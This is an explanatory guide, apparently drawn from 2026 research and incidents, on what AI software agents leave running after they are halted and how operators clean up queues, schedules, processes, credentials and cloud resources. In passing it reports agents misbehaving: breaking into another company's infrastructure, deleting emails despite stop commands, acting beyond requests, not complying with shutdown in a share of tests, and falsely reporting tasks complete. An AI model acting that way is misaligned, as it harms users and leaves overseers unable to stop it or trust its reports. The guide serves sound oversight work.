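# What an AI software agent leaves behind when it is stopped, and how to clean it up

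## Why stopping an agent does not undo its work

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as running commands or calling other services, and carries them out through tools. Companies use agents to write software, manage servers and deal with customers, often for hours with nobody watching. Sometimes a person has to stop an agent because it has misread its instructions, run up a bill or started deleting things. A *halt* ends the agent's own operation, so it chooses no further actions, but it does not undo the actions already taken. Jobs the agent scheduled still run, keys it created still work, and customers have read the emails it sent.

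A *leftover effect* is any activity, access or change that the agent caused and that remains after the agent is stopped. Dealing with leftover effects falls mainly to the *operator*, the organisation that runs the agent and gives it access to systems. The *developer*, the organisation that makes the AI model or the agent product, is often a different company.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under test broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not trace the intrusion to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had stopped it. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 smaller incidents from public bug trackers, all involving the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI. The user's intervention fully contained the problem in 6 cases, partly contained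 it in 8 and failed in 8. In the other 8, the user did not try to intervene or the record lacks this information. Yan chose well-documented cases, so these counts are not failure rates, but they support Yan's view that the state a stop button leaves behind matters more than whether a button exists.

### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called a harness, acts on that text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a loop in which the harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions in it, sends back the results, and repeats until the work is done.

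Suppose an agent is asked to cut the price of a kettle. The model outputs a short structured request that names a tool for setting prices, the product and the new price. The harness checks whether the agent is allowed to do this, then contacts the shop's database using a password that the model doesn't need to have. The database stores the new price and returns a confirmation, which the harness passes to the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, says "The model never runs anything on its own", and OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same division of labour.

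The new price is now in the database and would still be there if the model and the harness both disappeared. The same is true of most of what agents do. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) lists file writes, new processes, network calls, configuration changes and calls that alter data in outside services as agent actions. Nearly all of these leave their results outside the agent.

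Stopping an agent can also leave *in-flight actions*, which the agent sent before the halt and whose outcomes are not yet known. Guessing the outcome is risky. In one Codex incident that Yan describes, one component reported an error although another had already completed the change, and the retry created duplicate work.

### The systems an agent changes

A *process* is a running copy of a program. The operating system can end a process at any moment, but some of the other processes it started can keep running after it ends. Processes run on a *server*, a computer that does work for other computers over a network. Many companies rent their servers by the hour from a cloud provider. A *scheduled job* is a command that a system runs at set times, such as every hour, whether or not anyone is there. A *queue* is a list of tasks waiting to be done, such as emails to send. A separate process works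 through the queue and can continue long after the program that filled it has stopped.

A *credential* is a key, token, password or account that lets its holder use a system. API keys and session tokens are two important kinds for agents. An API key is a long string that one program sends to another to prove that it may make requests, and it can stay valid indefinitely. A session token serves the same purpose but expires after a limited time.

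A system's *configuration* is its settings, as opposed to its code. One common setting controls which ports are open to the internet; ports are the numbered entrances through which a server accepts network connections. A *deployment* puts a version of code into live use. A *package registry* is a public service from which programmers and programs download shared code. Many programs fetch new versions automatically, so a bad version can spread without anyone choosing to install it.

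### Four meanings of "stop"

People use the word "stop" loosely. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. An operator who reports having "stopped the agent" may have done any of these four things.

The mildest way to stop an agent is to end the model's turn, which Joshi defines as everything between the message that starts some work and the moment the harness gives control back to the user. The stop button in a chat window typically ends only the turn. The harness keeps running, its credentials still work, and the next message starts a new turn. That message may already be waiting. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, pressing Escape in Claude Code interrupts the turn, and any messages the user had queued then go to the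 model right away.

Ending a turn also does not reliably end the commands that the turn started. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keyboard interrupt, while their own harness was running a 30-second command. The harness immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work in all three runs. Joshi tested only one harness in one mode, but other frameworks have similar weaknesses. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing groups of agents, compares the stop functions built into common agent frameworks and finds that stopping work already under way is mostly cooperative, meaning that the running code has to reach a point where it checks for the stop. OpenAI's Agents SDK can cancel a tool that pauses to wait for something, but not one that runs without pausing. CrewAI has no stop function, only limits on time and the number of iterations.

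Typing "stop" is even weaker, because the word is more text for the model to act on. One Gemini CLI user in Yan's collection typed it when the agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing but then ran a command that discarded changes to the files, without checking for unsaved work.

Killing the process is more forceful because the operating system does not need the program's cooperation. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how an agent called OpenClaw began mass-deleting the Gmail inbox of an alignment director at Meta. The stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect, so she had to get to her computer and kill the process there. That stopped the agent, but more than 200 emails had already been permanently deleted.

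Killing an agent ends one process on one machine, and what else stops depends on the product. When a user exits Claude Code, it also ends the commands it was running in the background. Those commands keep running if the user instead moves the session to the background, which can look much like closing it. A scheduled task tied to a Claude Code session stops firing when the session exits, but Anthropic's *Scheduled tasks* warns that unexpired tasks can return when the user resumes that session. A task scheduled in Anthropic's cloud does not depend on the session.

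The agent itself may also come back. Sharma and Shah point out that a process is only one part of an agent, which can restart or move to another machine under the same identity. Stopping the agent can even trigger new activity. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. Someone has to disable that task before stopping the agent.

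In a third kind of stop, the operator withdraws the agent's access by revoking its credentials or closing its accounts. The harness may keep running and the model may keep producing requests, but other systems refuse them. Perez finds this approach attractive because revoking a credential or cutting a connection works whatever text the model produces.

In practice, cutting off an agent's access can fail to stop its work. Okta, a company that manages logins for other companies, tells administrators to shut off an agent by disabling its record, the linked application and the server that issues its tokens. The agent can then get no new tokens, but those it already has remain valid until they expire or someone revokes them. Perez adds that a harness cut off from one tool may retry, or reach the same end by another route. Revoking the agent's credentials also doesn't affect work that has already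 passed to another system. For example, a mail service sends the messages in its queue with its own credentials.

The last meaning of stopping an agent is taking its model out of service. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and it finished restoring access on July 1. This is the broadest of the four kinds of stop, because it affects every agent that uses the model. But it may do the least to stop any particular operator's agent, because the harness keeps running on the operator's own machines, with tool calls already issued. Joshi says harnesses commonly switch to a backup model when the first is overloaded or unavailable. An agent set up that way could keep working through a withdrawal with a different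 model choosing its actions, perhaps one from another company.

Perez extends the list of places to intervene down to the processors and the electricity supply, and finds that a halt there also fails to recall a message, cancel a payment or restore a database record. Perez calls these completed effects the "blind spot" of stopping. Cutting the power may even corrupt the logs that an investigator would need.

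### What remains after a halt

Leftover effects fall into four groups, according to what someone has to do about them first.

Some of what a stopped agent leaves behind keeps running: queues that are still emptying, scheduled jobs, rented servers, programs the agent launched and tasks it handed to other agents. Someone has to shut these down, and delay makes them worse. One user in Yan's collection limited an hourly schedule to 17 runs and later counted 116, though that count comes from the user's own reading of the logs.

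Access that stays valid after an agent is stopped is easy to overlook. A forgotten key may do no harm for months, but until someone revokes it, anyone who holds it can use it at any time, including a thief or the restarted agent.

An agent's changes to state, such as files, records, settings and deployed code, also remain after it stops. Undoing them requires first finding out what was there before. These changes also tend to get copied. Yan describes a Claude Code command that wrote an invisible stray character into a file. By the time the user noticed, days later, the damage was in the backups too, so restoring from a backup brought it back.

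Finally, some effects have already reached other people by the time the agent is stopped. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while testing what it could do in a booking system. When asked to undo this, the agent reported that it could not restore the member's place. The operator can do little alone in such a case, because the remedy depends partly on other people.

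This grouping is based on where an effect is and whether it is still growing. Effects in the same group can differ in whether they can be reversed exactly, offset by a further action, or not repaired at all.

### An invented case: one hour at an online shop

In this invented case, an online shop runs an operations agent to look after its computer systems. The agent starts at 13:00, and an employee stops it at 14:00.

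| What the agent did | When | Situation at 14:00 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put 300 customer emails in a sending queue | During the hour | 40 sent; 260 still to go, at 10 a minute | Continuing activity (260); received by outsiders (40) |
| Set up an hourly price-update job | During the hour | Next run due within the hour | Continuing activity |
| Started four servers | During the hour | All running, at $3 an hour each | Continuing activity |
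| Issued an API key | During the hour | Valid, with no expiry date | Valid access |
| Issued a session token | 13:30 | Valid until 01:30 | Valid access |
| Opened a database port to the internet | 13:20 | Still open | Changed state |
| Deployed a code change that rewrote 12,000 order records | 13:40 | New code live; records still in their rewritten form | Changed state |
| Published package version 2.4.1 | 13:45 | Available for anyone to download | Received by outsiders |

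Some rows could fit more than one group. The open port is a changed setting and also a way in for anyone who finds it. The deployed code is changed state, but it also keeps handling new orders.

If the mail queue, the job scheduler and the four servers all run separately from the agent, as they would in most companies, then ending the model's turn, killing the agent's process or withdrawing its model changes nothing in the table. Disabling the agent's account might leave even the two credentials working, because the API key is a separate credential that the agent issued, and the session token may last until 01:30 unless someone revokes it.

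The four servers together cost $12 an hour, or $288 if nobody notices them for a day. There is much less time to stop the emails. An employee who opens the queue at 14:10 can still hold back 160 of them, but by 14:26 they will all have been sent.

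## Ending work that is queued, scheduled or in progress

Most people who need to stop an agent will go for the agent itself first. It is often better to leave that until nearly last, because ending the agent can set off new work or make existing work harder to find. Lu proposes a *coordinated shutdown*, which stops the agent together with the work it has set in motion, including tasks it delegated to other agents or scheduled for later. Lu designed this for environments where companies test AI models, but the same problem comes up wherever agents run. A sensible order is:

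1. Disable the triggers and schedules that could start new work.
2. Pause the queues that hold waiting work.
3. Stop the other agents and processes that the agent started.
4. End the agent's own main process.
5. Find out what happened to its in-flight actions.

The early steps keep other systems from restarting what the later steps stop. If the employee at the online shop emptied the email queue first, a scheduled job could refill it, and if they killed the agent first, a schedule could restart it.

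Lu's example of a task that starts when the agent's regular signal stops shows most clearly why triggers need to be dealt with first. Engineers use such triggers to have a spare server take over when the main one crashes, for example. Suppose the agent sends a signal to a monitoring program every minute, and the program starts the task after three minutes without one. The task will start whether the agent crashed or was deliberately stopped. An employee who kills the agent at 14:00 will see new activity at 14:03 and may wrongly conclude that the agent is still running. Freezing the agent instead of killing it also triggers the task, because a frozen program sends no signals.

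Cancelling one task can also cause others to start. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system in which a manager splits a job into subtasks, some of which wait for others to finish. When the manager cancels a running subtask, the system kills its process but lets the subtasks waiting on it go ahead as if it had finished. Someone who wants the whole job to end should remove the waiting subtasks before cancelling the running one.

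With this order, the agent can keep acting while someone works through the first three steps. If it is deleting customer data, the operator should kill it immediately and then go through the list from the top, checking for anything the kill triggered.

All of this is much faster if the operator knows what the agent started. Lu's shutdown controller works from a record of the tasks each agent starts, schedules or delegates, and of the permissions those tasks use. This is an *action log*, a record of what the agent did, kept where the agent cannot alter it. Without one, the operator has to search every scheduler, queue and server the agent could reach.

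### Schedules and hosted agents

A scheduler is a separate program that runs all the time and starts each job on its list when the job is due. An agent schedules a job by adding it to that list, so the job can still run after the agent has stopped and its session has closed.

The shop's hourly price update would run 24 times a day, and the harm depends on what the job does. If it sets the price of a kettle to $40, the second run changes nothing. If it takes 5% off the current price, 24 runs would cut a $100 product to about $29. Programmers call the first kind of job *idempotent*, meaning that running it several times has the same effect as running it once.

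Some coding agents have their own schedulers. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents with operating systems and tested where the agents' controls fail. It confirmed Anthropic's warning that a scheduled task can return when a user resumes a Claude Code session. The task did not run within 200 seconds of resuming, but this was tested only in the non-interactive mode meant for scripts. It is safer to delete such a task than to assume that closing the session ended it.

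Scheduling is one of several ways for an agent's work to outlast the agent. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, asked a commercial coding agent to list every tool it had in one session and to sort what the tools could do into ten classes. Six of the classes leave something that survives a complete reset of the agent's working memory:

- committing code to a repository
- changing an outside service
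- publishing
- sending a message
- scheduling a future run
- starting another agent

Of the agent's 143 tools, 66 could do at least one of these things. Removing the tools for reaching the network would not close any of the six channels. The agent sorted the tools itself, using their descriptions, so another agent or reader might get a different count. The list is still a useful guide to where to look. Scheduling is the first place to check because it is the only channel that wakes the same agent, with a message the agent wrote to itself.

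Hosted agents, which run on a vendor's servers, are easy to lose track of. In August 2026 a user of the coding tool Cursor posted a complaint titled *My cloud environment burned all my tokens in 48h*. Over about 48 hours, one agent had run 199 times and another 264 times, and each had used nearly 200 million tokens, the units of text by which vendors charge. They stopped when the user archived them. The user thought that opening a link had started them. Cursor disputed this, saying that someone had started the agents from the user's account and that they kept going because the user's signed-in desktop app, phone app and programming interface kept sending them messages.

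According to the reply, the bigger problem was that most of the account's recent usage came from two automations that were starting new agents every few minutes, day and night. The default list of agents did not show them. Archiving agents one by one would never have caught up. On a hosted service, the operator should look for automations before stopping individual agents.

### Draining or purging a queue

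A worker is a program that takes tasks from a queue. When a worker takes a task, many queues hide it for a set time and delete it only once the worker confirms that it has finished. If the worker stops before confirming, the task reappears and another worker picks it up. This prevents crashes from losing tasks, but it also means that killing a worker doesn't cancel its task. If the worker had finished the task but stopped before confirming, the task will run twice.

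Pausing a queue stops workers from taking new messages and leaves the waiting ones in place. The operator can then *drain* the queue, letting the workers finish everything in it, or *purge* it, deleting everything. Draining makes sense when the messages are correct, or when a half-finished batch would be worse than a finished one. Purging makes sense when the messages are harmful and all of them came from the agent. Purging deletes evidence, so the operator should save a copy first. It may also miss a message that a worker had already taken, and that message may reappear later.

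At the shop, draining the queue would take 26 minutes and send all 260 remaining emails. That would be a bad choice if the agent had written the wrong refund amounts in them. If they are ordinary delivery notices, purging the queue would leave 260 customers without information they need. Pausing the queue delays the emails only briefly and gives the employee time to read a sample, release the good emails and delete the rest.

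Queued work can also continue after other signs indicate that it has stopped. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that has put a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees its process exit. All three signs are accurate, but none of them covers the queue, so a remote worker can still pick up the message and act on the reservation.

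Zhu and Wang propose a *fence* at the receiving service, which rejects any further action that depends on the stopped agent's authority. In their tests, cancelling the task did not stop an action that was already scheduled, but adding a fence did. They ran only a handful of simulations, which show that a fence can block such actions but not how often one would make a difference.

Zhu and Wang also warn against checking queues one at a time. One system may report that it has nothing to send just before it sends a message, and the next may report that it has received nothing just before the message arrives. The operator then misses the message even though both reports were true. The operator also should not shut down every worker that handled the agent's tasks, since a shared worker may be doing legitimate work for someone else.

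### Child processes and delegated agents

When one program starts another, the operating system records the first as the parent and the second as the child. If the parent ends first on Linux or macOS, the child keeps running and the system gives it a new parent, usually the first process started at boot (called init on Linux). The child's parent record then no longer links it to the agent, so child processes are easier to find and stop while the agent is still running.

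Coding agents often run a command inside a shell, a program that interprets commands, so the task number they report may belong to the shell and not the command. Li and colleagues tested how well three coding agents could stop a task by its number, with five runs for each agent. They replaced the model with a script so the results would depend only on the harness, and checked which processes were running instead of relying on what the tools reported.

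| Coding agent | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | The stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running under init |
| Codex CLI | It stopped the right task, by sending Ctrl-C to the task's terminal session |
| Gemini CLI | It listed background processes but had no tool for stopping them, and its numbers referred to the wrapper |

Five runs of one version of each product are enough to show that a reported stop needs checking against the operating system's list of processes, though not that these results always hold. Li and colleagues advise finding a process by distinctive text in its command rather than picking the newest one, because the agent's own commands may be newer.

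A more thorough method is to kill the whole *process group*, a set of related processes that the operating system can signal together. Joshi calls this clean but notes that it loses partial work. Killing the group can also miss a child process that has moved itself to another group.

Background commands can also restart the agent. *Sema Code* (2026) describes a coding system that passes long jobs, such as test suites, to a background manager so that the user can keep talking to the agent. When a job finishes, the system adds a notice to the agent's context, which prompts the model to look at the results and continue. If the user has ended only the model's turn, a test suite that finishes ten minutes later could restart the agent.

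Some work runs inside the agent's own process, where the operating system can't stop it separately. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks for building agents by cancelling a run while a tool was working and recording when the tool's effect occurred. The tests used no AI model. In all six, the effect could occur after the program that requested the cancellation had been told that the run was cancelled. Whether it did depended on details that an operator would rarely know, such as the programming language and whether the tool regularly paused to let other code run.

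Khan ran the same test on Temporal, a system that companies use to make long tasks survive crashes. Temporal delivers a cancellation only when a task sends a heartbeat, a regular message reporting that it is still working. A task that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and did nothing further, while an otherwise identical task without heartbeats completed its action after the cancellation. Long tasks should send heartbeats, and if a task doesn't, an operator who cancels it should assume that it may still finish.

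Agents that the stopped agent delegated work to are even harder to stop, since they may belong to another company. A2A is a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to one another. According to *Airlock*, it lets an operator cancel tasks only one at a time, and it guarantees only an attempt at cancellation. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message keep working on it after the stop. Zhu and Wang suggest recording one of three results for everything the operator tries to stop: stopped, still active, or unknown. If a system doesn't answer in time, the result is unknown, though many operators would be tempted to record it as stopped.

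### Killing the agent or letting it tidy up

Two signals are commonly used to end a process on Linux and macOS. The first gives the program a chance to clean up and exit, and the second ends it immediately. Operators commonly send the first, wait a few seconds, and send the second if the program is still running.

A program that is killed suddenly may never remove its *locks*, the markers that stop two programs from changing the same thing at the same time. Joshi describes a badly timed kill that left a lock and a running command behind. *Sema Code* warns that time limits that end commands abruptly throw away partial output and can leave the shared shell blocked, so that later commands hang. Sharma and Shah would have the system around the agent cancel outstanding requests, revoke tokens, close sessions and write a final record before the agent ends. They would also have it record a plan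 for dealing with the consequences of any requests it can't cancel.

The argument for killing an agent immediately is that giving it time to tidy up also gives a misbehaving agent more time to act. Agents do not always comply with a request to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven models and found non-compliance rates of 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% in three settings. One model reached 11.7% in one of those settings.

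Ordinary code in the harness can release locks, save output and close the log without involving the model, so these two concerns conflict less than they seem to. Joshi's rule is that once the harness accepts a stop, it starts no new tools and sends no new requests to the model. Under that rule, the agent can't use the extra seconds to choose further actions. But Li and colleagues report that none of the three coding agents they tested has a stop signal with a grace period that the harness enforces, so operators who want one will have to build it.

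A reasonable default is to block new actions, allow perhaps ten seconds for cleanup, and then kill the process. If the agent is destroying data, or if an attacker may control the harness, the operator should skip the cleanup time and accept a few stale locks.

### Actions with unknown outcomes

Suppose an agent asks a payment provider to charge a customer $50, and someone kills the agent before the reply arrives. The request may never have reached the provider, it may have succeeded with only the reply lost, or it may still be on its way, in which case the charge will go through later. A request that times out leaves the same three possibilities. Sending the request again without checking could charge the customer twice.

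Checking the provider's records first helps, but it doesn't cover the third possibility. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured this in 25,930 trials with nine models, using Limbo, a set of six simulated services that includes billing, email and software deployment. Limbo makes requests fail in twelve ways and keeps a hidden record of what actually happened. When only the reply was lost, the strongest models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of trials. They duplicated it in 56% of trials when the original request was still in flight, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice.

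Li proves that better models can't fully solve this problem. Suppose a request times out, and completed actions take up to a time *λ* to appear in the service's records. A recovery method that relies only on checking, and that always finishes the job within a time *T* if the original request was lost, must resend the request before *T* is up. If the original was instead delayed by more than *T* + *λ*, every check before the resend gives the same result as if it had been lost. The method therefore resends the request, the original arrives later, and the action happens twice.

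Waiting solves the problem only if the service guarantees a maximum delay *Δ*. The operator can then wait for *Δ* + *λ* and check once. Few services publish such a limit.

The better solution is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once, and if it receives the same key again, it returns the original result. When every service in Limbo accepted keys, the share of trials with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because agents left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second. *RetryBench* (2026), a related test of how models handle retries, cites a Limbo result that there were no duplicates in 432 cases where the agent reused the original key for a delayed request. It also notes that this protection depends on how long the service stores the key and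 on whether the repeated request has the same contents.

An operator cleaning up after an agent needs the original keys, which the action log should include, because the service treats a request with a new key as a new request. Resending a request with its old key is safe only if the operator still wants the action, since the resend will carry it out if the first request never arrived. For an unwanted charge, the operator should instead look up the charge and keep checking until the original request can no longer arrive.

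In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five policies for settling such cases in 37 scenarios they wrote, using simulated services. One policy simply stopped. The other four could check records, wait, retry, reverse a step or hand over to a person. A shared safety check blocked any action that could cause a further violation, such as a duplicate, in any situation consistent with the evidence.

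Each of the four active policies completed 28 of the 37 tasks in a way that could be certified as safe from the evidence. The policy of stopping immediately managed only 2, both of which were already complete at the start. It did poorly because it halted without investigating afterwards, so an operator can still halt an agent at once and have someone else do the checking later. Simple written rules completed as many tasks as an elaborate planner and used far less computing time, so an operator can follow a short checklist and lose little.

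Zhu and colleagues then let two small language models choose the recovery steps. The models reached a certified completion in 9 of 58 trials when given only the evidence, and in 30 when also given a planner's recommendation for the next step. Even with the recommendations, they proposed 123 unsafe actions (down from 317), which the safety check blocked. Larger models would probably do better, but the scenarios were easier than real life in one respect, because every policy was given in advance the ways each service might behave, including how late a delayed request could arrive.

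Their rule that an expired key does not justify a retry applies to cleanup that starts late. An operator who finds a day-old request whose key the service no longer stores should treat the request as if it never had a key. It is also unwise to rely on the agent's own account of what it finished, because in 90% of the Limbo trials that produced a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

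If the employee killed a worker while it was sending one of the shop's emails, nobody knows whether that email went out, and the queue may give it to another worker. The mail service in Limbo accepts no keys, and its search of sent messages runs two minutes behind. With a service like that, the employee should keep the message on hold, wait a few minutes and search for it. If the search doesn't find it, it may still go out, so they should resend it only if a missing email would be worse for the customer than a duplicate.

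## Withdrawing credentials and removing cloud resources

After the agent's jobs and queues have stopped, its credentials still work and the servers it rented still cost money. The operator should usually withdraw the credentials first, because anything that holds a working credential, such as a restarted agent, can recreate deleted servers.

### Disabling, deleting and expiry

An agent may hold credentials that its operator gave it, that it found in files, or that it created itself. Many are API keys, passwords or session tokens. Others belong to a *service account*, which is an account for a program instead of a person. An *SSH key* lets its holder log in to a server and run commands. The user keeps the private half of the key, and each server that accepts the key lists the public half. A *refresh token* is a longer-lived token that a program exchanges for new short-lived ones, so the program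 can keep working without a person logging in again.

| Credential | Disabling it | Deleting it | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Blocks requests until someone enables it again | Usually permanent, so every program that used it needs a new key | Often none |
| Password | Locking the account blocks new logins, but open sessions may continue | Changing the password has the same limit | Often none |
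| Service account | Blocks the account and all its keys | Also removes the account that other programs may use | None for the account; its keys may have one |
| SSH key | Someone has to remove the public half from every server; open connections continue | Deleting the private half does nothing about copies | None by default |
| Short-lived token | Works only if the service checks more than the token itself | Deleting one copy leaves the others working | Minutes to hours |
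| Refresh token | Stops it from getting new tokens, but those already issued keep working | Same as disabling | Days or months, or none |

Disabling is usually the better first step because the operator can reverse it if something important breaks. It also helps to act on the whole account rather than only the known key. According to Google Cloud's *Create and delete service account keys*, a service account can have up to 10 keys, which never expire by default, so deleting one could leave nine working.

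### Why some tokens outlast the account

Some session tokens are just long random strings that the service looks up in a database on every request. Deleting the database entry revokes the token.

Other tokens are self-contained. Each one lists its holder, what the holder may do and when the token expires, and carries a digital signature from the service that issued it. A service that receives the token checks the signature and the time but doesn't contact the issuer. This lets thousands of servers accept the token without sharing a database, but the issuer has no record it can delete to cancel the token. If a token expires at 01:30, it still works at 01:29 even if someone disabled the agent's account at 14:00 the day before. The receiving services can check each token against a list of cancelled ones, but this makes the checks slower. The issuer can also replace its signing key, but that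 invalidates everyone else's tokens too.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, combines the two approaches. A temporary credential remains valid until it expires, but AWS checks its permissions at every request, so a customer can make it useless by denying those permissions. The documentation can therefore look contradictory. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says that these credentials "cannot be revoked" before they expire, while *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says that customers can revoke them. The second page gives lifetimes from 15 minutes to 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours. Many agents instead use a *role*, a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily. A role session lasts one hour by default, or up to 12 hours if the customer chooses.

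AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains how to cut off a role's sessions. The customer presses a button, and AWS adds a rule that denies every action to anyone who took on the role before a cutoff time. AWS sets the cutoff about 30 seconds in the future so the rule also covers sessions that start while it is spreading through AWS's systems.

This rule works well against existing sessions, but an agent that is still allowed to take on the role can start a new, working session a minute later, so the operator has to remove that permission too. The rule doesn't affect long-term keys. It also cuts off everyone else using the role, and they may lose unsaved work, so it is better to give each agent its own role.

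Permissions can also come from the resource itself. A storage folder, for example, can have its own list of who may open it. If the operator only removes permissions from the agent's role, that list may still let the agent in, so the operator should add a rule that explicitly denies access. This doesn't work for temporary AWS credentials created by the root user, the account owner with full access, because nobody can change those credentials' permissions. An agent should therefore never have root access.

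### How long revocation takes

Cloud providers copy access rules to servers around the world, so a change takes time to reach them all. AWS says a policy change may take a few minutes. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives about two minutes for a typical policy change, and several minutes to hours for a change in group membership. Removing someone from a group generally takes longer to spread than adding them, so an operator in a hurry should deny the agent access directly instead of taking it out of a group.

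The delay can be much longer than the provider's website suggests. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, written by Leon for the security company Aikido, describes ten trials of creating a Google API key, deleting it, and then sending three to five requests a second until none had worked for several minutes. The deleted keys kept working for between 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. Google's newer keys for its Gemini models stopped working after about a minute, and service account keys after about five seconds.

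One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. A single refused request therefore doesn't show that a key has stopped working, because the next request may reach a server that still accepts the key. Google told Leon that it would not change this behavior. Leon advises assuming a deleted key still works for 30 minutes and monitoring its use until then. That is a sensible margin, though Leon notes that sending requests faster might reveal a longer window.

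### Credentials that create other credentials

Even a short delay before a deleted credential stops working can matter, because an agent or a thief can use it to create another. Leon mentions earlier research by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that deleted AWS keys worked for another four seconds, long enough to create new credentials.

Deleting a service account key does not revoke short-lived credentials already issued from it, according to Google Cloud's *Method* page on deleting these keys. To end those credentials, the operator has to disable the service account itself.

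Accounts the agent created are harder to deal with. If an agent uses an administrator's key to create a user account with its own password, the provider stores that account as a separate record that doesn't depend on the key. Revoking the key therefore leaves the account working. Providers have good reason for this design, because otherwise replacing a manager's key would lock out every employee whose account the manager had created with it.

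The operator therefore has to trace the credentials one by one:

1. Disable the credentials the agent is known to have held.
2. Search the audit log, the cloud provider's own record of activity, for keys, accounts and permissions that someone created with them.
3. Disable those, and search for anything created with them in turn.
4. Wait for the revocation delay to pass, then search again until nothing new appears.

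Disabling each credential before searching matters, because one that still works can produce another while the operator is reading the log.

On AWS, a program can set a *source identity* when it takes on a role. This name cannot be changed afterwards, and it carries over if the program uses that role to take on another. The operator can then block every session in the chain with one rule that denies access to that name, but only if the program set it when taking on the first role.

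*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information, including credentials, between tasks. It finds that the literature concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving this information than on governing it, recovering it or giving it up, which this kind of cleanup requires.

### Finding what the agent created

Sometimes the operator doesn't know what to look for. *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) describes how Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services he hadn't requested, and he wasn't sure what else it had touched. If an agent has opened an account with an outside company, the operator should take over the login before closing the account, since that login may be the only way in.

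For resources within a cloud account, the best place to start is the audit log. AWS's log is CloudTrail, which, according to AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM*, helps customers find out which users and accounts accessed their resources, when, and what they asked for. A log like this has gaps:

- If the agent borrowed an employee's credentials, its actions look like the employee's.
- If it set up a service that launches servers automatically, the later launches may appear under that service's name.
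- The log doesn't cover other cloud providers, or changes inside a server, such as a new SSH key in the server's list.

*Ownership tags* are labels on resources, such as "owner: operations agent". An employee can list everything with that label in seconds, but the list omits anything the agent didn't tag and any resource that can't be tagged. Blocking the creation of untagged resources is more reliable than instructing the agent to tag them. Tags also become outdated, since a server that the agent created for a test in March may be running part of the company's website by June.

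Agents often build cloud systems with tools such as Terraform, which create resources from a template. Terraform records what it built in a *state file*, which it can later use to delete those resources. The file doesn't cover anything the agent created by other means, and it may be lost if the agent kept it in a temporary folder. CloudFormation, AWS's own tool, keeps its records within AWS, so they aren't lost with the folder. But an agent can create several copies from the same template, and each one needs deleting.

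The operator should compare these records with the provider's current list of resources and investigate anything that has no known owner. The bill is a useful final check, but it shows only things that cost money, so it usually omits user accounts. This work is far simpler if the agent had its own cloud account, because everything in it is then either the agent's or something the operator put there for the agent.

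### What to delete first

Cloud resources depend on one another, so the operator should generally delete them in the reverse of the order in which they were built:

1. Anything that automatically replaces missing servers.
2. Web addresses and traffic routes that point to the servers.
3. The servers themselves.
4. Disks and databases, after saving any data worth keeping.
5. Network addresses, networks and their access rules.

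Providers often refuse to delete something that is still in use, such as a network with a server on it, so many mistakes in this order only produce an error message. The first two steps need the most care. If a service automatically replaces missing servers, every server the employee deletes will come back. If the employee gives up a server's network address while the company's web address still points to it, the provider may assign the network address to another customer, who would then receive the company's visitors.

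Terraform and CloudFormation can determine the deletion order automatically. They need permission to delete resources, so the operator should keep any role they use until deletion is finished.

An operator who is unsure whether a server is still needed should stop it instead of deleting it. The main disk usually survives, but anything in memory or on temporary disks is lost. The hourly charge for the server normally ends, though the disk still costs something. If an attacker may have controlled the agent, the memory could hold evidence, so it is better to disconnect the server from the network and copy its memory before stopping it. Otherwise, the operator can stop the server, save a copy of its disk, and delete the server a few weeks later if nobody has missed it.

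Stopping an agent doesn't always save money. Rojas (2026), in *A single idle cloud server racks up almost $4,000*, reports that a reserved server costs the full price even when nobody uses it. The figure in the title is for one server with powerful AI chips left idle over a long weekend.

### Why billing alerts come late

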